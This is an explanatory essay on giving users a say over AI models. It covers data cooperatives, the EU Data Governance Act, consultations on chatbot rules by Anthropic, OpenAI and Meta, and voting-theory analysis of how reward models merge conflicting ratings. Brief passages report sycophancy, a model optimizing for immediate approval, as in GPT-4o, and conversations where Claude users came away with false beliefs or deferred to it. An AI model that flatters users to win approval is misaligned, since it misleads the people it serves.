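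The cooperative would have more control if members wrote their corrections in a translation app that it ran. The app would send requests to a chatbot through the developer's business service. With OpenAI's service, for example, the cooperative would hold the corrections, and OpenAI couldn't train on them by default. The ban on helping competitors would still apply, unless the app used an open-weight model with a permissive license. The cooperative would also have to pay for every request and persuade translators to give up an app they already like.

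*From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* includes a working example of this approach for web search. Its program, PURESearch, runs on the member's own computer and reorders search results using labels such as "has a cookie banner". Members can add labels, and the program treats these as correct when it decides how far to trust other sources:

Reputation of a source = 1 − 2 × share of its labels that conflict with more trusted ones (or 0, if the result is negative)

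In PURESearch, which is only a proof of concept, a source that disagrees with the member on 10% of labels gets a reputation of 0.8, and one that disagrees on half or more gets 0. The member's feedback changes what the member sees, and the search company doesn't have to agree to anything or receive the labels. A chatbot cooperative could similarly rank several models' answers for its members, but this would not change the models.

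An agreement with the developer would solve most of these problems. Delacroix and Lawrence imagine that users would tell a website which trust they belong to, and the site would handle their data on the terms that trust had negotiated. But a developer has little reason to negotiate with a small cooperative, which will find it hard to grow because it has little to offer new members without an agreement.

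### Shares and votes in exchange for feedback

Users could exchange their feedback for a stake in the model instead of selling it. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) propose giving people who provide feedback an ownership stake or governance rights. They note that Sam Altman had expressed interest in giving "credits" to people whose feedback improves ChatGPT, and suggest that developers could go further and offer some form of shares. They extend the idea to experts who supply training examples, and to organizations that hold private data, such as medical records, and could manage its use on behalf of the people it concerns. A group of artists could also train an image model together and own it outright. Huang and Siddarth leave the details to further research.

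Credits, shares and votes give contributors different things. Credits are a discount on the product, while shares can gain value even while a company makes no profit. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sets aside 1% of its shares for contributors. That fund is worth $1 billion, which comes to $10 each if it is split among 100 million contributors, or $1,000 each if it goes only to the million most active. But if each share carries one vote, the contributors together have only 1% of the votes, which is too few to block anything.

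Contributors who want control would do better to ask for a specific power, such as a veto over changes to the feedback license. A company could attach that veto to a special class of share with almost no cash value. Shares without such a power might work against users, because a shareholder gains when the company makes more money from people's data.

A few organizations have offered contributors shares or votes. In 2018 US securities regulators cleared LunaDNA, a health research company, to issue shares to people who contributed their data. Contributors received about $21 worth of shares for a whole genome. LunaDNA later closed. When Reddit went public in 2024, it reserved about 8% of the shares on offer for a group that included its users and moderators, but they had to pay the full offer price.

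Facebook's user votes show that a right to vote gives users little power if the company can set an unreachable threshold and later withdraw the right. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, less than 0.1% of users, and 88% of them opposed the proposed changes. Facebook adopted the changes anyway, including one that abolished the votes.

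### Cooperatives and trusts in practice

Some of the longest-lived examples are in health. MIDATA, a Swiss nonprofit cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store health data and choose which research projects can use it. Account holders can become members and vote. MIDATA doesn't pay them for their data and puts any surplus back into its platform and research. Savvy Cooperative, a US company that patients can join for $34, pays people with medical conditions to take part in interviews, surveys and product tests for health companies. This is close to selling feedback, but Savvy's members give new answers on request, so they don't have to retrieve old ones from someone else's product.

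Drivers have had more trouble. Driver's Seat, founded in the United States in 2019, gave ride-hailing and delivery drivers an app that tracked their work and earnings. It planned to sell combined data to public agencies and share the profits among its members, but appears to have since wound down as a cooperative. In Europe, the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange has helped drivers demand their data from Uber and Ola. In 2021, an Amsterdam court rejected Uber's argument that drivers were abusing their right of access by trying to pool the data. In 2023, after years of litigation, an appeals court ordered both companies to disclose more.

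The arts have the clearest commercial successes. Stocksy, a Canadian cooperative owned by about a thousand photographers and other artists, had sales of more than $10 million in 2016. In 2025 STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, introduced a license for AI companies that want to train on its members' music. The British choir pilot mentioned earlier was smaller and more experimental. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 choirs for a 2024 exhibition in London, and the project tested whether a trustee could manage the recordings for the singers.

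Stocksy and STIM earn money because copyright lets them refuse a buyer. Savvy has no copyright over its members' opinions, but companies can't learn those opinions without asking the members. A cooperative of people who click thumbs-down has neither advantage. The translators would therefore probably earn more by selling new corrections to order than by licensing old ones. They would be running a worker-owned annotation company, competing with firms such as Mercor.

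### The EU's Data Governance Act

The EU has tried to create a market for trustworthy data intermediaries. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers services that connect people or companies that have data with those that want to use it. These include data cooperatives, which the Act describes as organizations that help members exercise their rights and negotiate terms on their behalf. An intermediary has to notify a national authority but doesn't need its permission to start, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*.

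The main requirement is neutrality. An intermediary may charge for its service, but it can't sell the data for its own profit or use it to build its own products. It must keep the service in a legal entity separate from any other business and act in the best interests of the individuals it serves. These rules would protect the translators from a manager who wanted to exploit their corrections, but they might also stop the cooperative from training and selling a reward model, which could be its most valuable product.

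The European Commission had expected 100 to 150 intermediaries to register, but only 27 had done so by November 2025. Its register later listed 33 in eight countries, 22 of them in France and the Netherlands. Many serve businesses in areas such as real estate and space data, so far fewer represent ordinary users.

National governments were partly to blame. In May 2024 the Commission began legal proceedings against 18 countries that had failed to name an authority, and six still hadn't done so by November 2025. Intermediaries also complained about the neutrality rules. In one survey of officials and experts, half called the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome.

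The Digital Omnibus amendments would move these rules into the EU's Data Act and make registration voluntary. The Commission estimates that the change could attract 21 to 36 more intermediaries, but it bases this on 150 existing ones. Applying the same percentage increases to the 27 that had registered would add about four to six.

The Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026) would let an intermediary sell additional services from the same company, as long as it kept them functionally separate. It would also let public bodies fund intermediaries. Under these changes, the translators could sell their reward model and might get a grant to start. An earlier Council draft required fair and non-discriminatory prices and access, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

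Critics fear that a voluntary scheme will protect people less. *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that the official trust label could end up existing in name only. The Commission accepts that oversight and trust could decline, but expects the effect to be limited because the market is so small. A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in 2026 called for stronger safeguards on transparency, accountability and secondary uses of data.

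The law has not changed yet. The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and now has to negotiate with Parliament, where the political groups were still far apart earlier that month (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). The Council wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). That would help any feedback cooperative, because a narrower definition could leave members unable to ask for their ratings.

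### Low take-up, running costs and capture

Most people will never join a data cooperative. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts could strengthen only people who already understand data, who are the least vulnerable. They suggest that governments could assign everyone else to a publicly funded default trust, with regular reminders that they can leave, much as some countries enroll workers in pensions. This would rely on the same inertia as the opt-out settings that AI companies use. Unlike those companies, a trustee would have to act in the interests of people who did nothing. Delacroix and Lawrence still urge great caution.

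*From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* offers a less paternalistic reply. A cooperative's members could accept settings that its staff maintain, just as most union members pay their dues and leave the negotiating to others. This makes membership easier, but it doesn't explain why people would join. A cooperative of specialists needs fewer members, since 2,000 translators could supply a useful share of the expert corrections in their languages.

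Running costs are a more serious obstacle for casual users. The Commission puts an intermediary's typical fixed costs at about €250,000 a year, including €150,000 for two and a half staff. A feedback cooperative with fixed costs of $250,000 that received the 42 cents per user from the earlier dividend example would need about 600,000 members to break even. If 1,000 experts each sold 20 hours of corrections at $85 an hour, they would bring in $1.7 million, and the same costs would take about 15% of it. Grants or shared software could lower the threshold, and one trust could store data for several others, as Delacroix and Lawrence suggest.

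Managers may also serve themselves or their largest customer. A cooperative that gets most of its income from one developer will find it hard to refuse that developer's terms, and members who rarely vote may not notice. Established collecting societies have failed in similar ways. In 2019 their international confederation temporarily expelled Spain's SGAE amid a dispute over members who had collected outsized royalties for music on late-night television.

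Safeguards such as outside audits, term limits for directors, and member approval of large contracts can reduce this risk. Trustees' legal duties also offer protection, but winning a lawsuit is of little use if the trustee can't pay. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore ask whether trustees should carry insurance and answer to a professional regulator. Such protections add to running costs, which small organizations already struggle to cover. For instance, the EU's requirement for a separate legal entity guards against conflicts of interest but can cost an intermediary up to €40,000 a year.

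Members can also leave. Delacroix and Lawrence want many competing trusts, so that people can move to one that suits them better. Competition should make managers more careful, but it could also split users into groups too small to bargain with a large developer.

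## Consulting users about how models behave

A company can give people some influence over its models without dealing with a cooperative or a trust, simply by asking them how the models should behave. Consultation of this kind gives people more than a feedback button does and less than a vote:

| | What people do | What the company learns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being counted | Rate, correct or abandon answers | Which answers suited the people who reacted | The company |
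| Being asked | Explain how a model should behave | What people want, and sometimes why | The company |
| A binding say | Vote or use a veto | What it has to do | The people who vote |

AI companies have run several consultations since 2023, and in the main ones they kept the final decision for themselves.

### What a rating leaves out

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about whether abortion is wrong by setting out the main arguments without taking a side. Two users who receive this answer press thumbs-down, one because they wanted an opinion and the other because they think a chatbot shouldn't discuss the subject at all. The company records the same judgment twice. A comment box would let both users explain themselves, but it wouldn't let them hear each other's reasons, ask why the company chose neutrality, or look for a rule they could both accept.

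Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, trace this limit to the design of the product. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and used the answers to analyze what ChatGPT's feedback features make easy or difficult. The features encouraged individuals to comment quickly and often on the model's performance, but discouraged group feedback and discussion among users. Comments went only from users to OpenAI. The respondents were mostly young and male, but this matters less than it would in an opinion poll because all users had the same feedback features.

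Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to spend less effort on matching answers to preferences and more on discussing with different groups what language models should be used for. A parent who thinks schools shouldn't grade essays with a chatbot can't express that by rating one of its grades.

Written comments are often too thin to help much. Sharma and colleagues quote examples such as "wrong" and "The flow is not natural". People routinely give better feedback to colleagues and students, so the team interviewed 16 regular chatbot users to find out what gets in the way. They identified four barriers: users struggle to reach a shared understanding with the chatbot, check whether its answer is right, put a complaint into words, and give enough detail.

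The team then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot with six aids for overcoming these barriers, and had 20 people try both it and ordinary ChatGPT. Participants gave more feedback, of higher quality, with FeedbackGPT. The study was small, but it suggests that companies get poor comments partly because of how they ask for them. Even if the comments improved, each would still come from one person and be about one conversation.

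### Early consultations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution here is a list of principles that a model uses to evaluate answers during training. The participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the organizers built the constitution from statements that had support across groups with different opinions.

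About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution, and the two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and math. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test that covered nine social categories.

Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products rather than switching to the public's. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights. That was a small result from so many statements, but the principle filled a gap in what Anthropic's staff had written.

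Polis users can vote on a statement but can't reply to it, so the consultation was not really a discussion. Selecting for agreement also removed the most contested ideas. For example, a statement that AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities divided the groups and was left out.

Two other early projects asked people to think harder about their views. *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial, funded by OpenAI, with 500 people chosen to represent the US population. The trial focused on divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone seeking advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about the values behind their answer, and participants then judged which values were wiser in that situation. In a 2024 paper on the trial, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman reported that 89% of participants thought the result was fair, even if others hadn't picked their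 value as the wisest.

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots came closest to a real discussion. Researchers polled 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after they read background material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. The forum's conclusions are hard to trace to any particular rule in Meta's products.

### OpenAI's public input on the Model Spec

In January 2024 OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products, as OODA Loop reported. A year later OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules.

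The team published its main consultation in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without having read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

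People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges two problems that weaken the 80% figure as evidence of public support. It had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement, and a different model might have applied the same rules differently.

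OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept, and nobody asked the participants to review the final wording.

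OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists three outcomes:

| What participants favored | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Rewrote the rule to allow it whatever the topic, politician or party |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Declined, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Agreed in principle but postponed it until it had better safeguards |

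OpenAI accepted one change, which clarified an existing rule, and held back two that would have altered what its models do. It had said that it was less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules. It also had a good reason to be careful about tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they had no occasion to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million such messages.

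A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the reasons behind people's rankings. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

The team tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria predicted the group's average ranking better than they predicted individual preferences, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order.

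Outsiders can read the criteria in this dataset and argue with them, which they can't do with thumbs ratings. Participants couldn't argue with the criteria that others added during the study because they didn't see them.

### Who writes the rules now

OpenAI introduced its 2025 consultation with the principle that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behavior for everyone, but its staff still write the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can comment or propose a change, that dozens have contributed text, and that representatives of many departments approve the final version. People outside the company can send feedback, which OpenAI credits with many changes since 2024.

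The Spec contains hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and defaults, which they can. For example, a user can have a chatbot insult them for fun, but can't get help building a bomb. Users therefore have a good deal of control over their own conversations, but none over the hard rules or the defaults that other people get.

OpenAI kept this division when it revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers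 direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

Users gained some freedom over style, because OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules and wants models to adapt to what people prefer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the order of authority basically unchanged. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also removed or played down guidance that was about more than style, such as "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone can reply, but OpenAI will decide whether to restore what it cut.

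In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the revised Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and, at the other extreme, one that privately decides what people really want. The passage is about conversations, but a company training on feedback faces the same two risks. Thumbs ratings, which helped produce the sycophantic GPT-4o, measure immediate approval. A company that ignores the ratings has to guess what people would prefer on reflection, unless it consults them.

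### Communities that design their own bots

When a system is small enough, people can do more than advise. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets members of an online community write and change the instructions for a shared AI bot. Outsiders or a few technically skilled members usually design such bots, which often don't suit everyone else.

A member first proposes a change, such as having the bot welcome newcomers. The tool then generates situations meant to expose gaps in the instructions or disagreements among members. For example, the bot might cheerfully greet a newcomer who has just posted about a death in the family. Members vote on and discuss the bot's behavior, edit the instructions, and put the change into effect once they broadly agree.

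In an online experiment, people found that these situations revealed more ways to improve a bot than standard test cases did, and had more potential to bring out disagreements. Six communities on Discord, a chat platform, then used the tool for five days to adapt bots to their own customs. Their decisions were binding, since no company had to approve them, but members could change only the bots' instructions, not the underlying model or the limits its developer had trained into it. Each community also already shared some norms, which makes agreement much easier than it would be among a billion ChatGPT users.

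### Reasons to consult, and reasons for doubt

The main argument for consulting users is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. A developer's defaults shape how millions of people get medical information or read about an election, and few of them helped choose those defaults. If they switch to another chatbot, they will be using defaults that another company chose.

Developers can also learn from consultation. The disability principle in Claude's constitution is a modest example. A company that relied on ratings might never have found it, because a thumbs-down from a blind user who can't follow an answer looks like any other thumbs-down.

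Some people doubt that the public knows enough to give useful advice. OpenAI's participants, for instance, judged erotica without having to consider child safety or the risk of emotional dependence. This is partly a fault of the method, since Meta's forum gave people time, information and access to experts. Any problem with uninformed views is also greater in ratings than in consultations, because companies already train models on clicks from people who have thought about the matter for a few seconds.

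A more serious risk is that majorities will exclude minority views. Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter version of their dataset by keeping up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, but that criterion is missing from the shorter version.

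Consultations may miss the views of small groups entirely. About 17 people judged each request in the full dataset. If a minority made up 1% of participants and OpenAI assigned requests at random, its members would have judged only about 15% of the requests. A larger sample would help, but a company that wants to know how a rule affects a small group would do better to deliberately recruit more of its members.

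Consultation can also be mostly publicity. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein classed it as a form of "tokenism" when people have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. This fits a company that asks for opinions and then reports only that it listened. OpenAI did better, because it released its data and gave its reasons for rejecting the proposals it turned down, so outsiders can criticize its decisions. But it also chose the questions, interpreted the answers and judged the results. Without giving up the final decision, OpenAI could let an independent body choose the questions and interpret the answers, and could promise in advance to answer every proposal that wins a certain level of support.

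### Contributors and people who never use the product

Companies have good reasons to ask people who send feedback about the product, but weaker reasons to give them extra authority over other people. Someone who has sent OpenAI a hundred careful corrections has put in work, knows how the model fails, and has to live with its defaults. That person might expect more say over the Model Spec than someone who has never opened ChatGPT. Work can justify payment or thanks, but it doesn't usually earn people extra votes, and giving contributors more say would favor the few percent of users who rate answers.

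In one request from OpenAI's study, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. If the chatbot gives useful advice, the manager may well press thumbs-up. The women who don't get the job have much more at stake, but they can't rate the answer and will probably never learn that a chatbot was involved. OpenAI consulted people who weren't in the manager's position, and they wanted the model to warn about the legal penalties and challenge the stereotype.

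Experienced contributors can overlook outsiders even when they mean well. Kuo and colleagues cite Wikipedia, where volunteers who patrol for vandalism built bots to reverse suspicious edits. The bots worked, but they also discouraged newcomers, whom Wikipedia needs.

Political theorists call the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it the all-affected principle. Its weakness is that a widely used chatbot affects almost everybody a little. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, the principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. A more practical version gives people more say when they have more at stake, which leads to different answers for different rules:

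| Rule | Who has most at stake | Who should have most say |
|---|---|---|
| How long or friendly answers are | The user | Each user, through settings |
| Whether to help a manager avoid hiring women | Job applicants | The public, with extra weight for likely victims |
| Whether to write political messages tailored to individuals | The voters who would receive them | The public, whether or not they use chatbots |
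| How much of a conversation a rating releases | People who rate answers | Contributors |

Contributors therefore have the stronger claim over what happens to their own feedback, and users have the stronger claim over matters that concern only themselves. When a model's behavior can harm someone outside the conversation, that person also has a claim, with or without an account. A consultation can include such people, whereas ratings come only from users. Anthropic's exercise and the trial with 500 Americans both recruited from the general public. OpenAI's participants varied in how much they used AI, but all had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

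## Whose values reach the model under each arrangement

A company can learn what people want from clicks, paid ratings or a consultation, but it usually has to combine conflicting judgments into a single model, using a procedure called an aggregation rule. A different rule, or a different mix of people giving feedback, can produce a different model even if every user is honest and nobody's views change.

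### How a reward model merges conflicting judgments

A reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who will read it. When the training data consists of choices between two answers, developers commonly fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

Chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula treats disagreement as random error around an opinion that everyone shares. That is reasonable if raters disagree because some of them misread an answer, but not if they want different things.

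Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of training ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. With three answers, each voter gives two points to their favorite, one to their second choice and none to the last. An answer therefore does well if people would often choose it over another answer picked at random.

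The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real products don't meet these conditions. A thumbs-down rates one answer rather than comparing two, companies decide which pairs to show, and developers combine user approval with other rewards. The Borda count is therefore an idealized description of one part of training, but it makes the effect of unequal participation easy to calculate.

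### One hundred users and three possible winners

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to leave their job. Answer X recommends a decision, Y sets out the options, and Z refers the user to a career adviser. The users rank the answers like this:

| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | X | Y | Z |
| 29 | Y | Z | X |
| 20 | Z | Y | X |

If everyone counts once, Y gets (51 × 1) + (29 × 2) + (20 × 1) = 129 points and wins. The result changes if some users rate more often than others:

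| Who rates | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally often | 102 | 129 | 69 | Y |
| The 51 rate ten times as often | 1,020 | 588 | 69 | X |
| The 20 rate ten times as often because of payment | 102 | 309 | 429 | Z |

Each of the 100 users has the same opinions in every row. Much smaller differences in how often users rate would also change the winner. X wins once the 51 users rate a little over one and a half times as often as the others, and Z wins once the 20 rate more than four times as often as the others.

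Withholding feedback can also change the result. If the 29 users who like Y best stop rating, X wins with 102 points, against 71 for Y and 40 for Z. Those 29 users like X least, so a data strike by people with similar views could push the model further from what they want.

A company can correct for frequent raters by giving each person the same total weight, which makes Y the winner again. To do this, it has to know which ratings came from the same person, which is harder once it has removed user IDs to protect privacy. Equal weights also can't recover the views of people who never rate anything.

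### Choosing a different rule

More than half of the users prefer X to both alternatives, yet Y wins when everyone counts equally. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can pass over an option that would beat every other one head-to-head. A developer could still reasonably prefer Y as a compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 49 people rank X last. Critics of Borda counts usually object that they favor bland answers over distinctive ones.

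Developers sometimes change the rule without meaning to, through a step that looks like data cleaning. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many well-known projects replace the individual votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. This amounts to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many contests they win. X beats both Y and Z by 51 to 49, so it would enter the data as the clear winner of both contests and replace Y as the overall winner.

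Other rules lead to other results:

| Rule | Result for the 100 users |
|---|---|
| Borda count | Y |
| Copeland's rule | X |
| Maximal lottery, which mixes answers only if none beats all the others | X |
| Random dictatorship, which follows one user picked at random | X 51% of the time, Y 29%, Z 20% |
| Avoid any group's last choice | Y |

The developer also decides how hard training pushes toward high scores. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues analyze, the chance that the finished model gives an answer is proportional to:

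Chance before training × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly training pushes the model toward higher-scoring answers. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the 100 users gives scores of about 0 for Y, −0.38 for X and −0.83 for Z. If the model was equally likely to give each answer before training, it would afterward give Y 47% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 10. With the same reward model, the model's answers would reflect some of the disagreement among users at β = 1 and almost none of it at β = 10.

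The result also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose they also rank a reworded copy of X that everyone likes slightly less than the original. If each person's ranking gives the four answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, X now beats Y by 202 to 178. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could happen by accident. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, but a developer would then have to decide what counts as similar.

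Reward models can get even unanimous judgments wrong. A practical reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so it can't set each one independently. Parameters that fit most of the comparisons can reverse one on which everybody agrees. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple model of this kind can score answer A below answer B even when every rater prefers A. Their proof doesn't show how often this happens.

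Choices between answers don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose including the information takes one unit of convenience from each of 80 richer students and gives ten units of benefit to each of 20 poorer students. Including it produces a net gain of 120 units, but the students would vote against it 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover average benefit from such choices alone, however many it collects.

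Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use voting theory to decide who gives input, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. Developers can use the theory to see how a training method handles disagreement, which they could then explain and defend. They can't use it alone to choose the best rule for combining feedback, because that depends on what they want to protect.

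### When raters answer strategically

Users who understand the rule may get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 30 of the 51 users who like X best claim to prefer Z to Y. Y drops from 129 points to 99, Z rises to 99, and X wins with 102. But if all 51 do this, Z wins with 120 points and they get the answer they like least. Misreporting works only if 28 to 32 of them do it, so an organized group would have a much better chance than individuals acting alone.

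In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined training methods designed for raters with different preferences. They proved that these methods aren't strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by giving false feedback. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the model's answers that nobody cares about.

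Preventing this can make the model worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can do k times worse than the best possible model. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

Their own method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median, under additional assumptions about the available answers. If five people want answers of 200, 400, 500, 600 and 800 words, both the mean and the median are 500. If the last person asks for 8,000 words instead, the mean rises to 1,940 but the median stays at 500. The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters can gain little by misreporting their preferences, and it improves as the number of raters and ratings grows. But it needs enough ratings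 from each person to estimate their preferences, so it suits a panel or a cooperative better than users who rarely give feedback.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that two other approaches, random dictatorship and a separate vote on each decision between two options, are strategyproof if people's preferences fit a standard simplified form. They also derive rules that maximize average benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. A college chatbot could use such a rule to keep information about grants, but the developer would need to know how much that information matters to poorer students, which clicks don't show.

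These results are mathematical and don't show how often real users lie. Someone who occasionally rates a recipe has little reason to lie, because one rating barely affects the model. A political campaign, a group of paid raters or a company with a commercial interest would have more to gain.

### Who gives feedback now

People rarely rate answers, even at work. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

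Paid raters have been an even smaller group. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one early OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in an Anthropic project about 20 workers supplied 80%. Volunteers are more numerous but not necessarily more representative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes data collected from more than 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages, but half of the data was in English and a fifth in German. It adds that replacing people with AI graders gives more control to whoever writes the graders' instructions.

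Ratings may also misrepresent the people who give them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, or leave moral judgments and personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, however, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe signs. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, so any thumbs-up they had given could have counted in favor of answers they no longer approved of. The higher ratings could also mean that some people do want to defer to a chatbot.

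### How preferences differ between groups

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these differences. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their answers from 1 to 100. Most participants agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average importance scores for these qualities were 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about how much alignment with values mattered, and its average score was 54. The aggregation rule therefore matters more for a question about religion or politics than for a faulty database command.

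The models' rankings depended on who judged them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model from Meta dropped seven in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral gained seven in Africa. These models are long out of date and some regional samples were small, so the exact shifts are less important than the general finding that rankings varied by region.

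Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for another. They took the model that each sample of participants rated highest on average and measured how well it suited other people. Samples of men tended to choose models that were worse for everyone else. When 100 white Americans chose instead of a representative 100, the average result for the US population was, if anything, slightly better. But non-white participants were worse off, which a company looking only at the average would have missed.

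No single model would have pleased most people. The most popular model in the US sample was a participant's favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

PRISM's sample also had gaps. All participants spoke English, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the sample included only one country in Africa and two in South America.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study at Meta, with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests that reflected different values, such as a religious or secular reply to someone struggling with a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their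 answers leaned toward secular values and personal autonomy. The models' answers matched only 41% of the preferences people had expressed.

Developers usually ask people to choose between answers that models have written, and better sampling of raters can't add values that those answers lack. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers included none that reflected traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. A religious user who sees four secular answers can pick only the least bad one, so the reward model doesn't learn what that user wanted.

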